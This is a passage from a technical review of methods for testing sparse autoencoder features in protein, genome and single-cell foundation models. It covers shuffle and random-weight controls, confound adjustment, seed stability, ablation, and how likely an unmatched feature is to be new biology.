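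The shuffle also has to preserve any structure that could produce agreement by chance. Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active residues within each protein, which controls for properties of whole proteins, such as length and species. But many features fire on runs of neighboring residues, and many labels cover runs too. Suppose a feature fires on 10 consecutive residues of a 200-residue protein, and a label covers 20 consecutive residues. Scattering the 10 active residues at random puts at least 8 of them inside the label about once in ten million shuffles. Moving the whole run to a random place does so 8% of the time. Scattering the residues makes chance agreement look much rarer than it is, which may have contributed to the high percentages for position and geometry. Sliding each pattern along the protein as a unit would be a fairer test.

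A stricter test is to hold out whole laboratories, as with clades. Researchers compare patients with controls within each laboratory whose data were not used to choose the feature, its threshold or any adjustment. If the difference disappears or reverses, it was probably specific to the original laboratories. Consistency across a few laboratories is weaker evidence than it seems, since five would all show a difference in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Laboratories that use the same kit may also share its artifacts.

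### When adjustment gives the wrong answer

Adjustment can remove a real biological signal. Suppose the variable in the example above is the length of DNA fragments in a blood sample instead of batch. The disease changes fragment length (correlation 0.50), and the feature responds to fragment length (correlation 0.80). The feature's correlation with the disease is again 0.40, and adjusting for fragment length again reduces it to zero, but this time the disease caused the whole pattern. The three correlations are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside knowledge of what causes what.

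Goodfire found an example in Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of DNA and its chemical marks. A version trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples relied mainly on patterns in the lengths of DNA fragments. These lengths depend on biology, but also on how a clinic handles blood, so a cautious researcher might have adjusted for them and removed the model's main signal. Goodfire instead built a simple classifier from the patterns, and it generalized better to an independent group of patients than previously reported types of biomarker. The signal is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the original dataset, although the classifier would also transfer if both studies had handled patients' blood differently from controls' blood.

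Adjustment can also create a spurious correlation. Suppose a feature and a disease are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.50 with the number of detected genes, because the disease and the cell activity behind the feature both raise that number. Adjusting for the number of detected genes then produces a partial correlation of −0.33 between the feature and the disease. Among cells with the same number of detected genes, those without the disease tend to have more of the activity behind the feature, which makes up for the increase the disease would have caused.

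Adjustment removes only part of a confound when the records are poor. Suppose the chemistry kit is the true cause in the first example, but the records list only the laboratory. The laboratory has a correlation of 0.80 with the kit and is connected to the feature and the disease only through the kit. Its correlations are then 0.64 with the feature and 0.40 with the disease. Adjusting for the laboratory leaves a partial correlation of 0.20 between the feature and the disease, although the true value is zero.

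A signal that remains after researchers adjust for a variable may still come from that variable. Civale and colleagues removed everything in Nucleotide Transformer v3's activations that a linear model could predict from 6-mer counts, then trained a classifier on the remainder. On the median dataset, its MCC was only 0.002 below that of a classifier trained on the 6-mer counts. The remainder carries useful information, but some of that information could be a nonlinear function of the same counts.

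Researchers can't adjust for a confound that nobody recorded. No metadata field, for example, would have revealed the viral enhancer that *Decode-gLM* traced to contaminated databases. But researchers can still calculate how strong a hidden variable would have to be. To fully explain a correlation of 0.40 between a feature and a disease, the hidden variable's correlations with each must multiply to at least 0.40, which means at least about 0.63 each if they are equal. If no recorded variable comes close to that threshold, a hidden one that reaches it is less plausible, though still possible.

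### Does the feature need a trained model?

To check whether a feature depends on what the model has learned, researchers randomize the model's weights, train a new SAE on its activations and score the new features the same way. If one of them scores as well for the same label, the original feature may reflect only the input and the model's architecture.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia text models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the words marked in new examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word received a fresh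 random vector. The SAEs trained on the other random versions could evidently still recover which token was present, as with the shuffled ESM-2.

The two kinds of model did differ in how the features' activity was spread over tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models as features became less tied to particular words, but it stayed low in the random models. Like token concentration, entropy is less informative for proteins, where even a zinc-site feature has low entropy.

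Heap and colleagues tested only text models, and their result does not hold for all of them. They found a clearer gap between trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia models. They also cite earlier studies in which trained models scored better than random ones, one on one-layer language models and another on models that play chess.

Simon and Zou's test of a shuffled ESM-2 is the closest biological replication, and it separated the trained model from the shuffled one much more clearly than the Pythia test did. Features from the shuffled model matched no Swiss-Prot labels. Simon and Zou tried 20 SAE configurations per layer for the trained model and only six for the shuffled one, but this can hardly explain the size of the gap. The results probably differ from Pythia's because of the scoring. A feature that fires on every glycine is easy to describe, so it would do well on the test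 that Heap and colleagues used, but it cannot pick out a binding site. Random weights are a harder baseline to beat for genome models, since an untrained Nucleotide Transformer still separated phage DNA from bacterial DNA fairly well.

A feature that passes this control may still be an artifact that the model learned in training, as the CMV enhancer showed, and one that fails may still reflect real biology that is already visible in the input.

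### Does it need a trained SAE?

A similar control randomizes parts of the SAE and leaves the model intact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions on the text models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A milder version let the decoder directions change during training, but kept each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

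| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are a serious warning about the measures, but the "partly random" versions can still learn a lot, especially the mildest one, which produced the reconstruction score in the table. In that version, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at a right angle to that point, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

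The stricter versions did worse. The SAE explained 58% of the variance with the decoder fixed and 60% with the encoder fixed. In the fixed-encoder version, only about 30% of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7. That version is the more relevant control for annotation matching because the encoder determines where a feature fires. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not conclude that SAEs are useless.

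They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. A TopK SAE recovered 43%. If biological models behave the same way, an SAE can reconstruct their activations well and still miss a rare motif.

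All these experiments used text models or artificial data. Researchers could easily repeat them on ESM-2 or Evo 2 by training an SAE with a fixed encoder and recording its best F1 for each label. A trained feature's match would count only if it clearly beat this control's best match for the same label. This would also correct for dictionary size, because with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any label by chance.

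### Training again with other random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's features depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed, matched their features one-to-one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarities of at least 0.7 with those of its match. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the text model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

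In the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs trained with two different seeds shared 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the type that Simon and Zou used, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Whether a feature recurs therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as on the feature.

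Many of the features that did not recur were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words.

A feature can fail to recur because another SAE divides the same information differently. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for zinc-binding sites where another has three, at right angles to one another. If the single feature is an equal mixture of the three, its cosine with each is 0.58, too low to count as shared. A feature can also fail to recur by chance. If each training run has a 30% chance of learning a feature, three new runs will all miss it 34% of the time.

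### The stability filter on Boltz-1

Stability could still be useful for choosing which features to study. Jedryszek and Crook tested this on 141 features from a middle layer of Boltz-1. They defined a feature's stability as the average cosine between its direction and those of its partners in two other SAEs. For each feature, a language model was given four protein segments where the feature fired and one intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time, compared with 20% by chance.

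Of the 141 features evaluated, 17 passed, or one in 8.3. Among features with a stability of at least 0.5, nine of 17 passed, or one in 1.9. Filtering by stability reduced the number of evaluations per interpretable feature about 4.4-fold (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.5).

However, the filter mostly kept features that track amino acid identity. Seven of the 17 passing features responded at least weakly to their preferred amino acid almost everywhere it occurred, and the filter kept six of them. The other ten fired on an amino acid only in certain contexts, and the filter kept three. Of the five features for functional sites, it kept only the one for lysines at binding sites, dropping the three for zinc binding and the one for the kinase motif.

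Jedryszek and Crook also looked for groups of features in the other SAEs that might jointly represent the lost motifs. The overlap averaged 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid features, so the instability does not seem to arise because the SAEs divide the same information differently. Across 21 layers, the feature that best matched an amino-acid label recurred in both other SAEs 56% of the time, compared with 15% for the feature that best matched a functional label.

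The intruder test itself favored amino-acid features. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly more than the language model's 34.3%. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other segments, the language model did no better than guessing. Its instructions to start from the amino acids probably strengthened this bias.

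A filter that needed no extra SAEs did better. Jedryszek and Crook selected the 25 features for which one amino acid made up at least half of the residues they fired on. These included 14 of the 17 passing features and four of the five functional-site features. But they noticed the pattern in the same 141 features they tested it on, so it needs confirmation on new features.

The study covers one layer of one model, with only five functional-site features, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. It still shows that a stable feature can be trivial and that a feature found in only one SAE can detect a real motif. Stability is therefore more useful for ranking candidates than for excluding them.

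Changing only the seed also cannot reveal artifacts in the data, because every SAE learns from the same activations, so a strong batch effect should recur in nearly every run. Training on activations from other laboratories or species is a stricter test, although *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that the choice of species also affects how well an SAE recovers human annotations.

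### What ablation and steering can show

Ablation and steering both change a feature's strength inside the model. For a small change, the effect on the output is approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{output} \approx \Delta f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

Here d_i is the feature's direction, and g measures how fast the output changes with each number in the activation. A feature can therefore have a large effect just because it fires strongly. A fair control removes other features that fire about as often and as strongly. If removing the chosen feature has no more effect than removing these controls, there is little evidence that the model relies on it.

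Setlur and colleagues ran such a test on ESM-2's predictions of which residues touch in the folded protein. They ablated 200 features in 947 proteins and compared them with control features that fired about as often. Ablating many of the chosen features shifted the predicted contacts as their geometric descriptions predicted, and by more than ablating the controls did. For one feature, the effect grew steadily across 11 ablation strengths. These results link the features to how the model represents protein shape, but the controls were matched only on how often they fired, so differences in how strongly the features fired could also explain the results.

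Interventions can distinguish one feature's direct influence on another from a shared cause. Two features in a single-cell model may fire together because both respond to deeply sequenced cells. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a follow-up to Kendiukhov's atlas, points out that joint activity in general cannot show whether one feature influences another, in which direction or how strongly. Ablating the earlier feature and measuring how the later one changes can show all three.

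Still, an effect on the output shows only that the model uses the feature. Suppose researchers train a model to predict a disease from data in which most patients come from laboratory A. The model may learn a feature for laboratory A that adds 2 to the log-odds of disease. Ablating it could lower a predicted probability from 88% to 50%, which is a large causal effect even though the feature represents the laboratory, not the disease.

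Foundation models use technical information too. Cheng and Zhang found that genome models assign higher probability to DNA with more As and Ts, so ablating a feature for AT content should change their predictions. Steering can reduce technical effects in single-cell models only because those models represent them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* used ablation to validate features in EpiBERT, but those features might distinguish between datasets as well as between cell lines and tissue. Even Ali's ablations of transcription-factor features needed composition matching to rule out an artifact.

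A successful intervention also does not prove that the SAE found the model's own units of computation. In the fact-editing test, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained filter to choose which of the features active on "Tokyo" to move to "Paris", trying to change the country without changing the language. Partly random SAEs worked as well as fully trained ones, presumably because the filter could combine many imperfect directions into a useful edit.

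An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. If two features carry the same information, removing either one can change the model's output very little. Ablating both would reveal this, but researchers first have to know which features overlap.

### Annotation and intervention in Hidden State Genomics

*Hidden State Genomics* shows how interventions can add evidence when features correlate inconsistently with annotations, as its Nucleotide Transformer features did. The researchers built two graphs linking DNA sequences to features, one for sequences that bind cisplatin and one for sequences that do not. They compared the features' importance in the two graphs using PageRank, which gives a high score to items linked to other well-connected items.

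This comparison is still correlational, so the researchers changed candidate features and measured the effect on a classifier that predicts cisplatin binding. Changing features that suppress the binding signal could make that signal collapse. Features associated with binding had cumulative effects, with each shifting the prediction further when others were present. Correlations alone would have made the two groups look like simple opposites.

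The collapse may occur because the features are central to how the model represents binding, or because changing them pushes the activation so far outside its normal range that the classifier no longer works. Applying changes of the same size to unrelated features would help distinguish these explanations.

Cisplatin also shows that sequence composition can carry biological signal. The drug binds mainly at neighboring guanines, so adjusting for guanine content would remove some of that signal. A better test would compare two groups of sequences with the same number of guanines, where the guanines are adjacent in one group and separated in the other. A feature for binding sites should respond more strongly to the first group, whereas a feature for guanine content should respond equally to both.

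The researchers conclude that the model represents fine-grained sequence patterns and conservation better than regulatory logic spread over long stretches of DNA. They limit this conclusion to the interventions they tried.

### What new data and laboratory experiments add

Computational tests can show what a feature responds to and whether the model uses it, but they can't show that a molecule behaves as the feature suggests, because every result comes from the same model and often from the same databases.

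Testing on independent data can show that a claim does not generalize. Setlur and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each feature's activity from protein geometry, then applied them to 50,000 families of microbial proteins known mainly from environmental DNA. In layer 4, geometry was a significant predictor for 93% of features on the original proteins, but only 376 of the 10,240 features (3.7%) had a median score above 0.5 on the new ones. Much of this drop is due to the stricter threshold. The predicted structures of the new proteins were also less reliable, so a low score does not prove that a pattern is absent.

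A second database does not always provide independent evidence. Simon and Zou found a feature that activates across about 80 residues of the peptidase S1 domain, including in a protein where Swiss-Prot does not list the domain. InterPro does, so the feature probably exposed a missing label. But InterPro identifies domains largely from sequence similarity, so the agreement shows that two methods recognize the same sequence pattern without establishing that the protein works as a peptidase.

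Another feature found by Simon and Zou suggests where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, though they note that these sites need further validation. A laboratory could change the suggested residues and measure whether the enzyme still binds both. It would also have to confirm that the altered enzyme still folds, because a misfolded protein loses its binding sites even if the changed residues were not part of them.

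*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* offers another set of testable predictions. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and their melting temperature measures how well they withstand heat. Some SAE features associated with high melting temperatures fire on known stabilizing elements, such as disulfide bonds. Others fire on residues that nobody had linked to stability. These residues might stabilize the nanobody, or they might be common in a group of related nanobodies that is stable for other reasons.

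Replacing the residues one at a time and measuring the melting temperature would distinguish these explanations. Because many substitutions destabilize a protein wherever they occur, the experiment also needs matched negatives: similar substitutions at equally buried positions where the feature is inactive. If those lower the melting temperature just as much, the feature does not mark residues that are especially important for stability.

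To test a suspected regulatory motif, researchers can place the DNA next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, then compare the intact motif with a scrambled version that has the same bases. If only the intact motif changes the gene's activity, base composition cannot explain the effect. A negative result is less conclusive because the motif may work only in another cell type or in its natural place on the chromosome.

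## What an unmatched feature is evidence for

Before following up an unmatched feature, a laboratory needs to know how likely it is to be new biology. The missing match is weak evidence for this, because databases have no entries for undiscovered motifs or for sequencing runs, so a feature that represents either one would go unmatched.

### What discarding the matches does

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 600 represent known biology, 100 represent new biology and 300 are artifacts. Annotation matching finds a label for 80% of the known biology, 5% of the new biology (through partial overlap with a known label) and 10% of the artifacts (through confounds). A researcher discards every matched feature, then applies a test that removes 80% of the remaining artifacts but also 10% of the remaining features that represent biology.

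| Kind of feature | In the dictionary | Unmatched | Left after the artifact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biology | 600 | 120 | 108 |
| New biology | 100 | 95 | 85.5 |
| Artifact | 300 | 270 | 54 |
| Total | 1,000 | 485 | 247.5 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an unmatched feature is new biology:

$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{unmatched}) = \frac{P(\text{unmatched}\mid\text{new})\,P(\text{new})}{P(\text{unmatched})} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.485} \approx 0.20$$

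Discarding the matched features doubles the share of new biology from 10% to 20%, but it also raises the share of artifacts from 30% to 56%. Most of the discarded features are known biology, so nearly three artifacts remain for every feature that reflects new biology. The lack of a match multiplies the odds of new biology over an artifact by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06.

The artifact test multiplies the same odds by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, and raises the share of new biology among the remaining features to about 35%. If a laboratory tested 20 of these features, about seven would be new biology, compared with four if it had picked from all the unmatched features.

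A perfect artifact test, which would remove every artifact and nothing else, would raise the share of new biology only to 44% (95 of the remaining 215 features), from 35% with the imperfect test, because 120 features for known biology also went unmatched. To remove those, researchers have to search other databases and the literature. If a search lets them identify 80% of the 108 that remain after the imperfect test, the share of new biology rises from 35% to 53%. A search costs far less than an experiment, so it should come first.

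The answer also depends on how much new biology the model has learned, which nobody knows. Suppose 20 of the dictionary's features represent new biology instead of 100, and the other 80 represent known biology. Among the features left after the artifact test, the share that represents new biology then falls from 35% to 9%. With 200 features for new biology and 500 for known biology, the share is 54%. Researchers who assume different numbers can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a feature is probably a discovery.

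### Unannotated features in the Geneformer atlas

In the March 2026 atlas of Geneformer and scGPT, Kendiukhov examined whether unannotated features were noise or biology missing from the databases. The tests covered four Geneformer layers but not scGPT.

One test grouped unannotated features whose lists of top 20 genes overlapped. Only 2% to 3% of these features formed clusters of their own. The clusters included programs for ribosomal proteins and for assembling mitochondrial complexes, both well-known biology.

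Another test used features that fire together. For each pair, Kendiukhov computed the pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

A PMI of 3 means that two features fire on the same token eight times as often as they would if they were independent. An algorithm then divided the network of linked features into modules. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unannotated features shared a module with annotated ones.

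Kendiukhov gives three reasons why this proves little. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together cover 96% to 99.5% of all features, so an unannotated feature will almost inevitably share a module with an annotated one. At layer 11, for example, the average module has about 570 features, and more than half of all features are annotated. Features may also fire together because they share statistical properties. Two features that respond to late positions in Geneformer's ranked gene lists would often fire on the same tokens, even if they shared no pathway. Finally, no perturbation experiment tested the unannotated features.

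Kendiukhov concludes that most unannotated features are not random noise, but this may be too strong. The network includes links with p < 0.001. If this threshold applied to each pair separately, a feature with no real partners would gain four or five links by chance among about 4,600 candidates. It would have a 99% chance of gaining at least one, which could be enough to place it in a module. A more informative test would check whether an unannotated feature's closest partners share a pathway more often than random features from the same module do.

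The few features outside every module were mostly unannotated, including 103 of the 104 at layer 5. They may fire too rarely for either method to find a pattern.

### Influential features without a label

Researchers can measure a feature's influence on the rest of the model without any database. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated each of 4,065 features at layer 5 of Geneformer in 20 leukemia cells and counted how many features at layers 6, 11 and 17 changed consistently, by more than half a standard deviation. The most influential feature affected 2,138 others, compared with an average of 343.

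Eight of the 20 most influential features had no annotation. Kendiukhov argues that earlier work missed important parts of the model's computation because it traced only well-annotated features. This is a fair criticism of how that work chose its features, but unannotated features were not overrepresented in the top 20. They made up 46% of all the features traced, so about nine would be expected there by chance. The ranking also does not adjust for how often or how strongly a feature fires, so a technical feature could rank highly just because it is common.

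The study also amplified 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. Half were unannotated. All three features from layer 17, two of them unannotated, shifted the model's predictions toward mature cells in every cell tested. This result links unannotated features to a biological process without relying on a pathway database.

However, the shifts were only about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity. Kendiukhov steered only these 14 features, so it is unclear whether amplifying other features at layer 17 would have the same effect. Mature and immature cells may also differ in how many genes are detected, and the comparison does not account for this.

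### Why 98.7% of predicted gene pairs looked novel

A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, converted links between features into predictions about genes. When ablating one feature changed another, the study paired the top genes of the first with the top genes of the second. Of the 975,369 gene pairs left after filtering, 98.7% had no established direct relationship.

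The paper cautions that this figure mostly reflects gaps in the databases. The gene lists come from co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active in the same cells, and curated databases seldom list pairs for that reason alone. Only 0.15% of the predictions matched a high-confidence protein interaction in STRING or a regulatory pair in TRRUST. The high-confidence part of STRING covers only about one in a thousand possible pairs of human proteins, so randomly chosen pairs would look almost as novel.

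The study then compared its predictions with CRISPRi experiments, in which researchers reduce one gene's activity and measure how the others respond. The predicted direction was correct for 56.4% of 282,250 pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if increases and decreases were equally common, but about 80% of the links in the main Geneformer analysis were negative. If 60% of the measured changes were also negative, predictions unrelated to those changes would still match their direction 56% of the time.

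Other results were also close to chance. The correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.038. Of 599 genes tested, 36 had more responding genes among their predicted targets than expected (p < 0.05), but about 30 would pass that threshold by chance.

All the features ablated in this study were among the best annotated in their layers. A feature can therefore match a database and still generate thousands of "novel" predictions that experiments do not support.

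### Describing unmatched protein features

Protein models provide better evidence that unmatched features can be informative. Simon and Zou sampled 1,200 ESM-2 features and gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Swiss-Prot records of proteins that activated each feature to different degrees. Claude described each feature, then used the description to predict the feature's maximum activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

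The accuracy of the descriptions had a correlation of only 0.11 with how well the features matched Swiss-Prot labels. Many unmatched features therefore follow patterns regular enough to describe and predict. One fires on a type of beta helix built from repeated six-residue units, which Swiss-Prot does not label.

This is good evidence against noise, but it does not rule out several technical explanations. The records given to Claude included each protein's organism, length and family. If a feature fired on proteins from one genus, a description naming the genus would predict the feature's activity well. Claude also predicted only one number per protein, so the test did not measure where in the protein the feature fires. Simon and Zou's control with shuffled ESM-2 weights covered the matches to Swiss-Prot labels, not these descriptions.

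Two of the examples of missing annotations, the features for the Nudix box and the peptidase S1 domain, match Swiss-Prot labels. They reveal gaps in the database, but they are not evidence about unmatched features. The feature that suggests sugar and magnesium binding sites in bacterial enzymes is more relevant because it has no Swiss-Prot match. In one protein, it activates next to annotated binding sites, which suggests where the sites might be in similar proteins.

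Claude also describes this feature as firing around residues 280 to 450, so researchers should apply the shift test for position. If the feature passes, it counts mainly as known biology, since biochemists already know this family of enzymes. The new information would be where the sites are in particular proteins.

### Explaining features by local geometry

Setlur and colleagues found that the local shape of a protein can partly explain many features that database labels miss. They described each residue by 44 measurements of the 21 residues centered on it, including how the chain bends and twists, how many contacts it makes and its rough amino-acid composition. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements where each feature fires.

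Most predictions were weak, but about 6% of the geometrically annotated features in layer 4 scored above 0.6, compared with about 0.01 expected from random guessing. Geometry also showed that four features matching the same ATPase domain in InterPro fired on different parts of it.

This study tested more technical explanations than Simon and Zou did with their descriptions. It included position and short sequence motifs as competing explanations, and it controlled for species and length by shuffling within proteins. It also sampled at most one protein from each group of similar sequences, so large families of near-copies could not dominate the results.

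For some features, geometry was the only significant explanation. Simple position effects and short motifs are unlikely to account for these. Most features, however, had several significant explanations, so the tests do not identify a single cause for them.

The measurements come mostly from AlphaFold's predicted structures. AlphaFold uses related sequences to predict a structure, so a geometric pattern may partly reflect membership in a protein family. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this may be circular, and they checked a small set of experimentally determined structures. That check addresses errors in AlphaFold's predictions, but it can't rule out family membership as the explanation, because proteins in the same family also have similar real structures.

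A geometric explanation also does not make a feature new. Biochemists have long known about helices, sheets and turns, so a feature that fires on one of them represents known biology missing from the database labels. Each unmatched feature explained this way leaves one fewer candidate for discovery.

### The argument for using SAEs to find unknowns

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that SAEs are more useful when researchers do not know which concept to look for. They note that the main negative results about SAEs concern concepts that researchers specified in advance. In one benchmark of 113 text-classification tasks, for example, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations did at least as well as classifiers trained on SAE features.

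They use "unknown" to mean that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher might use an SAE to discover that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, although everyone knows what surprise is. Finding a biological mechanism that nobody has described is much harder.

Their argument relies on being able to check each suggestion without the SAE. If a feature suggests that surprise matters, researchers can have people or a language model label the headlines for surprise, then test whether those labels predict clicks. An unreliable feature then does little harm, because the test uses the labels instead of the feature.

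The same approach works for proteins when a feature suggests a known property, such as a disulfide bond. But researchers can't directly label residues for a property that nobody has described yet. They would first have to turn the feature into an explicit rule, such as a sequence pattern, and then test the rule on new proteins or in the laboratory.

Relabeling also does not remove confounds. Surprising headlines might get more clicks because busier websites publish more of them, and accurate labels would not reveal this. Peng and colleagues mention biological models only in passing and do not test technical explanations for their features. Their paper gives good reason to use SAEs to generate hypotheses, but it provides no estimate of how many unmatched biological features are discoveries.

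### Whether artifacts are useful findings

Peng and colleagues also argue that finding spurious features is a worthwhile use of SAEs, especially in health research, where models have repeatedly relied on signals they should not use. *Decode-gLM* reports a biological example, a CMV enhancer feature that revealed contaminated training data. On this view, the 270 unmatched artifacts in the invented dictionary could be findings too.

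A feature that nobody can explain does not help people who check models and datasets to clean a database or redesign an experiment. If the feature is an artifact, it becomes useful to them once someone has identified its cause, which requires the same tests as a search for new biology.

Some artifacts are also more useful than others. A feature that responds to contamination can lead researchers to correct a database, while a fragment of a massive activation mainly shows that the SAE needs better training.

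Artifacts can be useful to find, but their usefulness is not evidence that unmatched features are probably new biology. Researchers who look for new motifs and find a batch effect have learned something about their data, and should report it that way.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

Researchers can make four different claims about an unmatched feature, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

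| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents this | The feature depends on trained weights, and ablating it changes the output more than ablating equally active features | It may represent a laboratory or a contaminant |
| This is not an artifact we tested for | The feature passes tests for named technical variables, and those tests catch known artifacts of the same kinds | An untested or unrecorded variable may explain it |
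| This is biology | Changing the sequence or the cell has the predicted effect in an experiment with suitable controls | It may already be in textbooks |
| This is new | Specialists find no earlier description in other databases or the literature | An earlier description may use different terms |

Finding the feature again with another random seed helps support the first claim, that the model represents something, but it is not essential because direct tests on the model's activations can also show this.

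The second claim should always name the variables, because a test for one artifact can miss another. A test that shifts the token frame cannot detect contamination, and a search for vector sequences cannot detect a length effect. Researchers should also measure how often each test catches artifacts whose cause they already know, such as the hundreds of spurious transcription-factor features that GC content and repeats produced in Ali's study before composition matching. Without such a measurement, like the 80% removal rate in the invented example, nobody can calculate how much a passed test should raise confidence.

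The third claim needs evidence from outside the model, such as the laboratory tests already described for binding sites and regulatory motifs. For a gene program, researchers can perturb the genes in cells and check whether the cells respond as predicted. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because both may have learned from the same contaminated or unevenly sampled data.

An experiment that supports the third claim does not establish the fourth. In the invented example, 108 features for known biology remain after the artifact test, and all of them could pass a well-designed experiment. The databases used for matching also do not reliably show whether a pattern is new, because a specialist may recognize one that none of them includes.

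The CMV enhancer feature satisfies only two of the four claims: the model represents the enhancer, and the enhancer is real biology.
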